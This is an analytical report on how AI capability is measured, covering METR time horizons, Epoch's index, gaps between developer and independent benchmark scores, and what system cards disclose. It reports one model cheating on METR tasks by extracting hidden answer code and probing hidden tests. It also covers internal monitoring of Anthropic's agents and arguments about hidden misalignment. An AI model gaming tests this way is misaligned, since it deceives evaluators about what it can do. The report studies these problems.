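METR's scale has the advantage of a unit that people understand. METR records how long skilled people take to complete a task, has models attempt the same task, and fits a curve of success against the logarithm of the human time:

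chance of success = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log₂ h − log₂ t)))

Here t is the time a person needs, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the model's time horizon at 50% success. This is the same kind of curve as in the ECI, with the logarithm of h as the ability and the logarithm of t as the difficulty. But METR bases difficulty on the time people need, while Epoch infers it from the models' scores.

Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* explains that METR reads an 80% horizon off the same curve as the 50% horizon, and calls the 80% figure more useful for deciding how much work to hand over without checking it. If the odds of success halve each time a task's length doubles, the 80% horizon is a quarter of the 50% horizon, because the odds must rise from even to four to one. A model with a 50% horizon of 16 hours would then have an 80% horizon of four hours. Because both figures come from one curve, the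 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon.

On this scale, steady progress means a constant doubling time. AISI estimates from METR's results that the 80% horizon for software tasks has doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024. When Epoch launched the ECI, five points corresponded roughly to one doubling of METR's horizon, so 15 points a year would mean a doubling every four months. The two estimates are similar but not fully independent, because METR's horizons are among the 59 benchmarks in the ECI.

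The estimates for individual models are much rougher than the trend. In November 2025, METR gave OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max a 50% horizon of 162 minutes, with a range of 75 to 350, and judged the model to be on trend. The top of that range is more than two doublings above the bottom, or about nine months of progress at AISI's rate, so a model could be several months ahead of the trend and still appear to be on it.

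### GPT-5.6 Sol and the shortage of long tasks

In June 2026 the method failed on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR (2026) reported that the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it used its intermediate submissions to find out what the hidden tests were.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gave a 50% time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95% interval from 5 to 40. Counting it as success gave more than 270 hours. Excluding attempts that involved cheating gave 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours, or more than five years of full-time work at the upper end. METR does not consider any of these estimates robust. The gap between 11.3 and 270 hours is more than four and a half doublings, so the choice of scoring rule can change the estimate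 as much as a year and a half of progress would.

Counting every cheating attempt as a failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting these attempts as successes credits it with work it did not do. METR used the long-term trend and other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had shared, to conclude that Sol was not significantly beyond the best existing models. Sol's ECI value of 161.1, slightly below Fable 5's, supports that conclusion. The 270-hour figure alone would have indicated a huge capability shift.

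The intervals are also wide because METR has few long tasks. To estimate the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs tasks that the model often fails. If the model solves nearly everything, the 50% point must be beyond the longest tasks, but the estimate of how far beyond depends on the assumed shape of the curve. Long tasks are expensive to add because someone has to design them and pay experts to spend days on them. In January 2026, METR increased the number of its tasks that take eight hours or more from 14 to 31, according to Metavert. Even so, leaving out Sol's cheating attempts removed all the data for several of the most informative tasks.

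On 20 November, METR published results from a revised suite in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. The human completion times for the longest tasks are estimates. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take humans about a working week, and that time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months.

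A rough calculation suggests that this result continues the earlier trend. Globaia puts METR's longest time horizon in April 2026 at about 17 hours, already in the range that METR considered less reliable. Five months later, the horizon would be 39 hours if it doubled every 4.2 months, or 45 hours if it doubled every 3.6 months. Both are about a working week, so the result cannot show whether progress has sped up, especially since METR changed the tasks in between.

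A longer horizon also does not mean that models have improved equally at everything. Newsroom America reports that METR asked models to design new evaluations and that its staff found none of the designs useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can most easily train models on work that a computer can check, and most of the tasks behind these trends are that kind of work.

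Naam goes further in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, arguing that data from inside OpenAI and Google show much shorter horizons on real work than the benchmarks imply, and that OpenAI's 80% horizon on real tasks grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend predicts. This is a serious objection to using benchmark horizons to forecast useful work. It's weaker evidence that capabilities have stalled, because four months is a short period and employees may give a better model harder tasks, which would hold down its success rate.

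### A shift that a general index can miss

AISI's cyber tests show that a shift can be clear in one field while a general index stays on its earlier trend. AISI revised its doubling time for task length from eight months, the figure the UK government announced in 2025, to 4.7 months. Over a year, tasks get nearly three times as long at the first rate and almost six times as long at the second.

The revised estimate does not prove that progress sped up, because AISI had few models, and even fewer for the earlier estimate. AISI checked whether the newer estimate depended on any one model by leaving out each in turn, and the doubling times stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months, well below eight. The later results for Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 are stronger evidence, because both models far exceeded the two trends, which AISI had estimated before testing these models. AISI could not tell whether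 this was a one-off jump or a new, faster trend.

AISI also could not tell how large the jump was. The suite has only six tasks of eight hours or more, and the longest is 12 hours. GPT-5.5 solved five of the six every time, even with the limit on tokens. AISI had timed people on just over a third of its tasks and relied on expert estimates for the rest. These problems make the new doubling time very uncertain, but they do not explain why both models did so much better than their predecessors on the same tasks under the same limit.

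The ECI gave no such signal. Epoch AI scores GPT-5.5 at 158.7, about 1.5 points below the general trend for its release date. The more powerful GPT-5.5 Pro was 1.6 points above the trend, well within the prediction interval. This is expected, because only a few of the index's 59 benchmarks, such as Cybench and ExploitBench, test hacking. If a model improves sharply at hacking and normally at everything else, its overall score will stay close to the trend. Epoch AI also calculates a separate cyber index, which includes benchmarks that the general one leaves out.

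Following many specialised tests creates a different risk, because each added test is another chance for a false alarm. If 20 independent tests each have a 5% chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one is 64%. AISI's result is unlikely to be due to chance, though, because two models from different companies beat the trend and Mythos Preview also did better in simulated attacks on whole networks.

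### Faster progress at one company

METR reported a different kind of acceleration on 5 November 2026, after studying Anthropic's internal data for more than two months. It found that Anthropic's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026). The figure comes from Anthropic's own version of the ECI. According to hugobowne in *Epoch AI*, the company added hundreds of benchmarks, most of them internal, and its values are not directly comparable with Epoch's.

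In a rough check using Epoch's public table, Anthropic's models gained 12.9 points a year between Claude 3 Opus in February 2024 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in September 2025. From then until Fable 5 in June 2026, they gained 22.4 points a year, which is 1.7 times as fast. Anthropic gave the same ratio in its Haiku 5.5 system card. But if the calculation stops at Claude Opus 4.8, which came out 12 days before Fable 5, the ratio is only 1.3, so one model accounts for much of the apparent acceleration.

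thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts that someone looking only at public models could see a single jump and otherwise steady progress. He argues that the unreleased models rule this out. METR included them, which is the main reason its figure is higher than Anthropic's. Outsiders cannot check this properly, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most useful. METR also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the period it used for comparison, and that the index may exaggerate the real improvement because it measures tasks that are easy to check.

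A capability shift concerns the best models from any company, so even a real acceleration at Anthropic would not necessarily be one. In September 2025, Sonnet 4.5 was three points behind GPT-5, and by June, Fable 5 was in the lead. Some of Anthropic's progress was therefore catching up, and the best public score kept rising at about 14 points a year. If Anthropic's unreleased models are now pulling ahead, the public index will reflect that only after the company releases them, and perhaps not clearly until some months later.

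## Do developers' own scores agree with independent ones?

Developers' scores are usually close to independent ones when both parties test the same model in a similar way. The evidence is limited, though, because for most combinations of model and benchmark, only one organisation has published a score. Large disagreements do occur, often because the two parties used different harnesses, settings or versions of the model. Developers also choose which results to publish, which can push published scores up even when each one is accurate.

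### One benchmark, eight developers

The most direct comparison comes from Epoch AI, which took the best model it had tested from each of eight developers and compared its own score on GPQA Diamond with the published one. None of the eight differences was statistically significant. Mistral had not published a score, so Epoch used one from an outside evaluator that the company endorsed. The other seven compare a developer's own figure with an independent one:

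| Model | Developer's score (%) | Epoch AI's score (%) | Difference (points) | Difference needed for significance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5 | 85.7 | 84.5 | +1.2 | 4.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.1 | 74.9 | 73.2 | +1.7 | 6.3 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 71.5 | 71.7 | −0.2 | 6.3 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 69.8 | 67.0 | +2.8 | 5.5 |
| Grok 4 | 87.5 | 87.0 | +0.5 | 3.9 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 86.4 | 84.8 | +1.6 | 5.1 |
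| Qwen 3 | 71.1 | 70.7 | +0.4 | 5.3 |

The last column is 1.96 times Epoch's standard error, which measures how much a score would typically vary by chance. A developer's score passes the test if it differs from Epoch's by less than this, so a developer could have exaggerated by three points without Epoch noticing. Epoch would miss even an exaggeration as large as the figure in the last column half the time. The result is good evidence that none of these developers inflated its score by ten points, but weak evidence about inflation of less than five.

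Across all seven comparisons, the developers' scores average 1.1 points higher than Epoch's, and six of the seven are higher. If honest scores were equally likely to fall above or below Epoch's, at least six of seven would be higher about 6% of the time, so this could be luck. If the errors are independent, the 95% interval for the average gap is roughly −0.9 to 3.1 points. Developers may therefore report slightly high scores on this test, but they are unlikely to exaggerate by five points on average.

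Epoch tested only one model per developer, and a different choice could have changed the conclusion. Its score for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, for instance, was about ten points below Anthropic's. Two testers can also easily run GPQA Diamond the same way, because the model only has to choose among four answers. Testers have to make many more decisions when a test has a model work with software tools for hours.

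### Few scores have a second source

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) gathered 101,955 results for 5,816 models, published up to June 2026. For 98.2% of its 49,865 model-benchmark pairs, the results came from only one party. That party was often not the developer. For example, OpenAI supplied only 27 of the 213 results for GPT-5. Developers were the sole source for 15.1% of results on agentic benchmarks, in which a model acts through software tools, but for only 0.8% on safety benchmarks.

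Reuel and colleagues counted scores as divergent if they differed by more than 5% of the scale, or five points on a test scored from 0 to 100. They found divergence in 7.2% of pairs with more than one source, but in 51.9% (94 of 181) of groups of scores from different organisations for the same model, benchmark and metric. The rates are far apart because the denominators differ. About 900 pairs had more than one source, so at least 700 of them apparently had no two directly comparable scores, and the 7.2% rate includes these as agreeing. The 51.9% rate is therefore the better measure of how often comparable scores disagree.

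Chance alone would not produce that much disagreement, because two scores that each have a standard error of 2.5 points would differ by more than five points only about 16% of the time. Differences in set-up presumably explain much of the rest. But the 51.9% does not measure inflation, because it counts differences regardless of which score is higher or who reported it.

Some of the disagreements are between two outside testers. Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, gave Llama 3.2 a score of 20.9% on MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, while Arcadia Impact gave it 61.8%. A gap that wide may mean they tested different sizes of the model, or that the database merged results it should have kept separate. Reuel and colleagues warn that such merging errors could inflate their divergence rate.

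Explaining a disagreement between scores requires knowing how each party ran the test. For 180 pairs with results from both the developer and a third party, Reuel and colleagues looked for two basic settings, the temperature (which controls how random a model's answers are) and the output length limit. Developers supplied 0.0% of this information and third parties 16.6%. These figures are based on what was recorded in the database, so they may miss settings that a developer mentioned in a footnote.

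Comparisons with rival models have a related problem. *The novelty exposed* (2026) examined 40 technical reports on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Only eight of the reports included any third-party evaluation. In eight, the developers reran the rival models under a single set-up, while in 22 they copied some or all of the rivals' scores from other reports. A table in one of those 22 may mix results from several set-ups, so a difference between two models could come from the models or from how their developers tested them.

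### One model, two harnesses

GPT-6 Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 show how much two accurate scores can differ. The benchmark consists of unfamiliar turn-based games without instructions, and models score higher if they use fewer moves. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the benchmark, ran Astra with two harnesses. Its report, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, gives Astra's best score as 62.7% with one harness and 99.9% with the other.

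In the Standard harness, Astra could carry forward only its own notes. The Provider Adapter harness used OpenAI's own features to preserve the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and to condense long histories. This difference affected scores more than reasoning effort did. With reasoning effort set to "none", Astra scored 96.7% in the Provider Adapter harness, 34 points above its best result in the Standard harness. The 99.9% run was also cheaper, at $18,817 against $26,098.

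OpenAI had complained about the official harness in July. *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (OpenAI, 2026) explains that the harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history exceeded 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model produced about a sixth as much output.

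OpenAI's 99.9% is the better evidence of what Astra can do on these games under suitable conditions, because OpenAI's customers can use both features. The Standard harness is better for comparing companies, because it gives every model the same minimal interface. Many reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. TNW acknowledged making this mistake itself in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*. On the Standard harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%, which is still a very large rise.

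ARC Prize produced both the 62.7% and the 99.9% scores, so the gap between them is not a disagreement between a developer and an independent tester. OpenAI's and ARC Prize's scores agree closely when the harness is the same. OpenAI's launch page gave 99.99%, according to TNW, and ARC Prize got 99.9% with the Provider Adapter.

Much smaller choices can also have large effects. Berriche, Shalby and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmark Scores Are Pipeline-Dependent*, tested ten models on eight cybersecurity benchmarks. The software for one benchmark stopped a model's output at the first line break, which cut Qwen3.6 off while it was still reasoning and before it had answered. Fixing this and related settings added 85.9 points to Qwen3.6's score.

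The line-break problem affected only one model, but a problem with formatting markers affected four of the ten, and those four scored a median of 81.3 points below comparable models. Changing how the final answer was extracted from a model's output shifted eight models' scores by a median of 1.3 points, but by 79.7 in the worst case. When Berriche and colleagues ran all the models through one standard harness, nine of the ten moved at least three places in the rankings on at least one benchmark.

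Two testers can even score the same output differently. *Rollout Cards* (Masters, Liu and Albrecht, 2026) regraded stored results from several benchmarks and found that changing only the scoring rule could move a score by up to 20.9 points. The gap was that large on MLE-Bench, a set of machine-learning competitions, where the pass rate was 34.2% under one definition of success and 13.3% under another. On a test of customer-service tasks, GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet swapped places in the ranking when the grader changed.

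Technical failures create a similar ambiguity. Suppose a model solves 63 of 100 tasks and crashes on ten others. A tester who counts the crashes as failures reports 63%, while one who leaves them out reports 70%. Readers would need the number of crashes to reconcile the two scores. Masters and colleagues checked 50 popular code repositories for training and testing models and found that none gave the number of failed or skipped runs next to the score.

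### Chance and unreliable graders

Scores also vary by chance when two testers use identical software. If a benchmark has n questions and a model answers a share p of them correctly, the standard error of its score is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

GPQA Diamond has 198 questions. For GPT-5's score of 84.5%, the formula gives a standard error of √(0.845 × 0.155/198) = 0.026, or 2.6 points, so a 95% interval extends about five points in each direction. Epoch's standard error for GPT-5 was slightly smaller, at 2.2 points, probably because asking each question several times averages out some of the variation in the model's answers. Repeating the questions cannot remove the rest of the error, which arises because a set of only 198 questions may happen to suit the model better or worse than another set would.

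The developers and Epoch used the same questions, so a lucky set of questions would have helped both and cannot explain a gap between their scores. Epoch's test nevertheless allows for this luck, which makes it less likely to detect exaggeration. The test also leaves out random variation in the developer's own run, which has the opposite effect. Comparing the two parties' answers question by question would solve both problems, but published reports usually give only the final score.

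A few answers can change the score on a small benchmark a great deal. In *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra’s evaluation metrics* (2026), Forlini compared archived copies of OpenAI's launch page for Astra and found that it first gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 87.8% on the corrected FrontierMath Tier 4, then 78%, then 83%. These percentages match 36, 32 and 34 correct answers on the benchmark's 41 private problems, so four answers account for the drop of nearly ten points.

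AI graders add noise of their own. LiveMCPBench relies on such a grader, and Vaghasiya and colleagues got scores from 57.9% to 76.8% when they evaluated one set-up on it 23 times. If the scores followed a normal distribution, this range would imply a standard deviation of about five points. Two runs of the same model would then differ by more than seven points about a third of the time, so a developer and an outsider who each ran the benchmark once could easily disagree by that much without either doing anything wrong.

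### Choosing which result to publish

Random variation becomes a bias when a developer tests several variants and publishes only the best score. Suppose it has ten variants of a model, each of which would average 70% over many runs. If a single score has a random error with a standard deviation of two points, the best of the ten will average:

70 + 1.54 × 2 ≈ 73.1

The 1.54 is the average of the largest of ten draws from a standard normal distribution. With two variants it falls to 0.56, and the best score averages 71.1. With 50 it rises to 2.25, and the best score averages 74.5. An independent tester who reran the best-scoring variant would get about 70, even though the developer reported its score accurately. If the variants differ in ability, part of the gain is real and should remain in a rerun.

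Epoch's test could easily miss a three-point gap. Choosing the higher-scoring of two equally good variants would be enough to produce the average gap of 1.1 points in its seven comparisons. The comparisons neither show nor rule out that developers did this.

OpenAI discloses on its launch page for Astra that the scores are "the maximum at any effort", according to Forlini. In ARC Prize's results with the Provider Adapter, Astra scored between 96.7% and 99.9% at six levels of reasoning effort, averaging 98.3%. The top score came from the "high" setting rather than "max", which got 98.6%, so luck may have decided which setting came first. Reporting the top score instead of the average adds less than two points here, but it could add more on a benchmark with noisier scores.

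There is more systematic evidence for embedding models, which turn text into numbers so that software can search or compare it. *One prompt is not enough* (2026) tested such models with many plausible prompts and found that most published scores were above the median result. This need not be deliberate, because a developer may report the score from the prompt that worked best during development. Some of the gap may also be legitimate if the developer designed the model for a particular prompt.

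The best-known dispute about selection concerns Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. In *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025), Singh, Nan and colleagues argued that the site let a few large developers test many private variants and publish only the best result. The site's operators replied that this was fair because other developers were also free to submit more models. That is a reasonable answer to a complaint about favouritism, but it leaves a statistical problem, because the best of many noisy scores is too high even if every developer has the same opportunity. Counting only votes cast after the developer has chosen its variant would remove the part of the gain that comes from luck.

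Developers sometimes test a different model from the one they release. In 2025, critics accused Meta of boosting Llama 4's scores by using an internal version. Meta denied it, but Yann LeCun, its former chief AI scientist, later said the company had "fudged" the results. OpenAI's o3 had raised a similar question in December 2024, because the company obtained its FrontierMath score of over 25% internally, with very generous computing time. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI’s o3 AI model scores lower* describes that score as probably an upper bound, and an independent test later gave a lower one.

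Developers also choose which figures to give for their rivals. *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?* (Chan, July 2024) pointed out that Anthropic had compared Claude 3 Opus with scores for the original GPT-4 from a year earlier. The newer GPT-4 Turbo beat Opus on more than half of the benchmarks with results for both. OpenAI reported a score of 88.7% for GPT-4o on MMLU, an older knowledge test, using a prompt that made the model reason step by step, but tested the other models without such a prompt. Without that prompt, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. Chan still considered specific claims about benchmark results "almost always correct" but thought the broader claims that companies based on them were much less reliable.

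OpenAI's revisions to the Astra page raise the same concern about comparisons. Forlini found that the company raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score on its internal version of ExploitBench from 5.5% to 11.5%. OpenAI later said it might restore the lower figure because the higher one came from a reasoning level that customers cannot buy. It also changed Astra's rate of false statements on an internal test from 4.2% to 2%, then back to 4.2%. Other changes helped Anthropic, whose Fable 5.1 gained 1.5 points on a medical benchmark. OpenAI describes the revisions as fixes and says scores can vary by a few points depending on the exact version, harness and run. Vincent Sunn Chen of Snorkel AI says late changes are normal, but he wants companies to state what has changed in the test whenever they revise a score.

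Accurate scores can also give a flattering impression if a developer picks favourable benchmarks. Artificial Analysis's index of general ability, which combines several tests, put Astra level with Sol at launch and five points behind Fable 5.1, according to TNW. That result is much less impressive than the rise on ARC-AGI-3, though it does not contradict OpenAI's figures, since the index covers different tests. Small leads also need caution. Oh (2026), in *State-of-the-Art Claims Require State-of-the-Art Evidence*, argues that a slightly higher average does not show that a model is better at most of the tasks behind it.

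*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that independent organisations run every benchmark that developers report at release. Epoch and Artificial Analysis already rerun some public benchmarks after release, but most people cite the developers' numbers. Under the proposal, companies could also submit their private tests, so that outsiders could run them on rival models without publishing the questions. Independent testing would prevent a developer from picking the best of its own runs, provided that it had to name the final model and settings beforehand, but the developer could still train the model with those benchmarks in mind.

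## What do system cards and risk reports add, and what do they leave out?

System cards and risk reports contain evidence that outsiders cannot get elsewhere, such as how a model behaves without its safeguards and how much of the developer's own research it does. They also give the developer's reasons for deciding that a model does or does not need stronger precautions. However, they often leave out details readers need to check those reasons, and their wording can make a judgement look like a measurement.

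### From a page or two to 244 pages

In 2019, Margaret Mitchell and colleagues proposed the model card, a one- or two-page document that a developer would publish with a trained model. It would describe the model's purpose, the data its developers had used, and how well it worked for different groups of people. One of their examples was a program that detects smiles in photographs. The main worry with such a model was that it might work worse for some people than for others, which a short chart could show.

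General-purpose models need far more explanation. Anthropic's May 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.8 has 244 pages, according to *Opus 4.8's System Card Puts a Contradiction on the Table* (2026). OpenAI's cards are much shorter. In *GPT 5.5*, thezvi called one of them "stingy" after reading two of Anthropic's.

Anthropic publishes a system card with each new model, and it now publishes risk reports too. It explained in February 2026 that risk reports are due every three to six months and cover more than system cards do. For example, Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August describes how the company monitors its own AI agents and covers a model it had not released, known only as Model 2.

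### What only the developer can report

System cards can report capabilities that outsiders might be unable to measure because the public model refuses the task. To avoid such refusals, Anthropic made a version of Claude Opus 5.5 with reduced safety training and had it plan and run a simulated covert influence campaign. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5, this version did better than Claude Opus 5 and slightly worse than Claude Mythos 5.1.

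The card also includes results that Anthropic had no commercial reason to advertise. In a test without the safeguards that customers get, Opus 5.5 refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison. A company gains little by inventing such a result, so it is more credible than a flattering one from the same source.

Only developers can observe training, and some risk arguments depend on what happened during it. The August risk report considers whether Anthropic's models might be misaligned, meaning they pursue aims the company did not intend. It argues through eight claims that the risk is low. One step is that the specific training processes behind these models are "somewhat unlikely" to have produced hidden, general misalignment. Outsiders who do not know how Anthropic trained the models can neither make nor refute that argument, but they can see that the conclusion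 depends on it. Anthropic also lists ways the whole case could fail, for instance if its models are better at acting covertly than the company believes.

Developers also know how they use models themselves. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time on Anthropic's main internal platform in August 2026. An automatic monitor checked each action in advance and blocked over 21,000 of more than a billion decisions that month, or about one in 47,000. Another system flagged about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review, and about 50 of those went to human reviewers. These figures are good evidence of the scale of internal deployment but much weaker evidence that it was safe, because a low block rate could mean either that the agents rarely misbehaved or that the monitor missed most of their misbehavior.

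### How Anthropic decided that Opus 5.5 is below CB-2

Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, has two capability thresholds for chemical and biological weapons: CB-1, for help with making known weapons, and CB-2, for help with making novel ones. In the system card for Opus 5.5, Anthropic treats the model as having CB-1 but not CB-2 capabilities.

The evidence for the CB-2 decision comes from chemical and biological evaluations. Opus 5.5's results differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1's, and Opus 5.5 did not improve on several weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in Mythos 5.1.

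Anthropic infers from this that Opus 5.5 has limited ability to substitute for scarce human expertise. This assumes that the weaknesses would persist outside the tests, even with better elicitation and a patient user who corrects the model's mistakes, and that the remaining weaknesses are serious enough to limit that ability. Anthropic refers only to "several" weaknesses, so the model may have improved on others, and a team of attackers may already have some of the skills it lacks.

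Anthropic judged that this limitation is large enough to keep the model below the threshold, but no test can determine how well a model must substitute for an expert to cross it. Anthropic also chose to keep the expanded biological safeguards it had already applied to Claude Fable 5 and Claude Fable 5.1.

Much of this reasoning depends on an earlier decision about a different model. Mythos 5.1 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.1 with fewer restrictions, according to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the two, published three weeks before the card for Opus 5.5. According to thezvi's *Claude Opus 5*, Anthropic took a similar approach in the summer, treating Opus 5 as passing the thresholds that it had treated earlier models as passing, and as failing those that Mythos had failed. thezvi considers this sensible for models of similar ability. But if Anthropic was wrong about Mythos, it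 will repeat the mistake with every model that it compares with Mythos. Small differences can also add up. If each of five releases scores three points higher than the one before, none differs much from its predecessor, but the fifth is 15 points above the model that the company originally assessed.

The CB-2 threshold has also changed. In *Claude Opus 4.8*, thezvi points out that its description went from significantly helping threat actors to functionally substituting for scarce human expertise. Anthropic called this a clarification in the Opus 4.8 card and a revision in the policy. "Revision" is more accurate because the new test is harder to meet. A model that saved a competent team months of work without replacing any of its experts could cross the old threshold but not the new one. The finding on Opus 5.5 uses the new test, so it is not directly comparable with findings from before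 the change.

### "Has it", "cannot rule it out" and "treat it as having it"

Developers use similar wording to make different claims when they report threshold decisions. OpenAI determined that the GPT-6.2 models meet its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, which means it claims they have the capability. That claim needs positive evidence, such as a successful attack in a realistic test.

When a developer says it cannot rule out a capability, it is describing the limits of its evidence. Anthropic had clearly ruled out that any earlier model had crossed the relevant threshold for weapons. When it released Claude Opus 4 in May 2025, it could no longer do so, but it had not determined that the model had crossed the threshold. This can happen because the model has improved or because the tests are so easy that safe models pass them as well as dangerous ones.

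To treat a model as having a capability is to make a decision about safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent, a system that carries out tasks on a computer, as "High" in biology and chemistry. It added that it had no definitive evidence that the system could meaningfully help a novice to cause severe biological harm. This can be reasonable even if the developer thinks the capability is unlikely. Suppose that p is the probability that the model has it, L is the expected harm from releasing such a model without the safeguards, and c is the cost of adding them. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, precaution is worthwhile when:

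p × L > c

If the harm would cost 50 times as much as the safeguards, a probability above 2% is enough to justify them. Anyone who counts "High" models to track capabilities should therefore count those rated "High" as a precaution separately. Otherwise, a company that becomes more cautious will appear to have built more dangerous models.

Anthropic's statement "We treat Opus 5.5 as having CB-1 capabilities" could report a finding or a precaution. The other half of the sentence means that Anthropic is not applying the precautions it would need for CB-2, which is a weaker claim than saying it has ruled out CB-2.

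### How Anthropic arrived at 26%

Some evidence in company reports comes from measures the company designed itself. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* introduced several, including an index of how much of Anthropic's AI research Claude performs. By this measure, Claude "led" 26% of the work in August, up from less than 1% in February.

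The index uses a scale from Epoch AI that runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where it works with no human involvement. At AL3, AI collaborates and can do large parts of a task under close direction. At AL4, or "leads", it can complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. None of Claude's work that Anthropic measured reached AL5, and more than 90% was at AL3 or above. In *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, Ghaffary describes Claude as collaborating on about 90% of the work, but that share includes the 26% it led, so collaboration alone accounts for about 64%.

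凤凰网's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), an article on a Chinese news site, describes how Anthropic measured the automation of its internal AI research and development. Anthropic took about 15,000 tasks from its work records, Slack messages and other documents for July 2026 and arranged them into 542 categories at several levels of detail, with 378 at the finest level. Claude then investigated how staff carried out each kind of task and how much AI contributed. A separate Claude grader assigned the automation level.

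Anthropic acknowledges the risk of using AI to assess AI-generated work, according to Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. A fairly small bias could matter, because so much of the work is one level below "leads". Suppose Claude really led 15% of the work and collaborated on 77%. A grader that wrongly moved one in seven of the collaborative tasks up a level would add 11 percentage points and report 26%. The 1% reported for February makes a bias of that size less likely, if the same grader produced it, because the grader would have reported more unless Claude was then collaborating on less than about 7% of the work.

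The rise is therefore better evidence than the exact level, though it probably exaggerates how suddenly Claude's contribution grew. Many tasks may have been just below AL4 in February, and a modest improvement could have raised them all to AL4. The index also measures the amount of work rather than its value, so Claude could lead a quarter of the tasks without contributing a quarter of the ideas that improve the next model.

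### Is that compatible with research not having doubled in speed?

Five days after Anthropic published the 26% figure, it stated in the Opus 5.5 card that its internal measures did not show a sustained doubling of the pace of development due to AI. Both can be true. Suppose that the shares in the index are shares of working time, and that Claude makes the work it leads ten times as fast and the collaborative work 1.5 times as fast, while the remaining 10% takes as long as before. The overall speed-up is:

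1 / (0.26/10 + 0.64/1.5 + 0.10) ≈ 1.8

If the collaborative work goes 1.8 times as fast instead, research overall goes 2.1 times as fast. So whether research has doubled in speed depends largely on how much Claude helps with work it does not lead, which the index does not measure. The real speed-up would be lower if researchers often had to wait for computing power.

Surveys of staff do not resolve this, because nobody knows how to convert individual productivity into overall progress. Anthropic claims that the productivity gain would have to be roughly ten times larger than the one it observed to double overall progress. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that people working five times as fast would be enough, and that working 40 times as fast would have a much larger effect than a doubling. A fourfold gain is therefore close to the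 threshold by the post's conversion but far from it by Anthropic's. The survey answers are also unreliable. By October, staff using Anthropic's best internal model reported that it made them about 12 times as productive, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, but METR considered these answers very weak evidence.

METR had already criticised Anthropic's use of a staff survey. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in the February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. It objected to the survey's sample size, framing and coarse questions. It also thought Anthropic had overlooked that AI could greatly speed up research before automating it fully. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* adds that the report relied substantially on non-public evidence,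 including the survey and internal tests of research ability. METR could ask Anthropic more than two dozen questions about this evidence, but ordinary readers had only the report.

In the Opus 5.5 system card, Anthropic cites external testing as consistent with its view that the model is far from replacing its researchers. That wording is appropriately cautious given the limits of the testing. METR (2026) reports that it had ten business days of access, used five tasks, and did not set out to verify whether the model complied with any particular threshold.

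METR's November estimate that Anthropic's progress had become 1.9 times as fast makes the card's finding look less certain. According to Infobae, METR attributes roughly 80% of the current acceleration to AI. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, it has made progress about 1.7 times as fast, which is still below two. At the top of METR's interval, 2.8, the same calculation gives 2.4. Ajeya Cotra of METR, quoted by thezvi, thinks Anthropic has already crossed its threshold for "dramatic acceleration".

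The card may also have gone out of date. METR's data included three unreleased models, which finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express. Anthropic published the card in late September, when at least some of the evidence from the newest model could not have existed yet.

### What documentation studies count

Several studies have measured what developers leave out, and their results depend heavily on the sample and the scoring. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) examined 100 model cards on Hugging Face. For each of 11 topics, it recorded whether the card covered the topic in detail, only mentioned it or left it out. More than 90% of cards covered the model's architecture, evaluation metrics and computing requirements.

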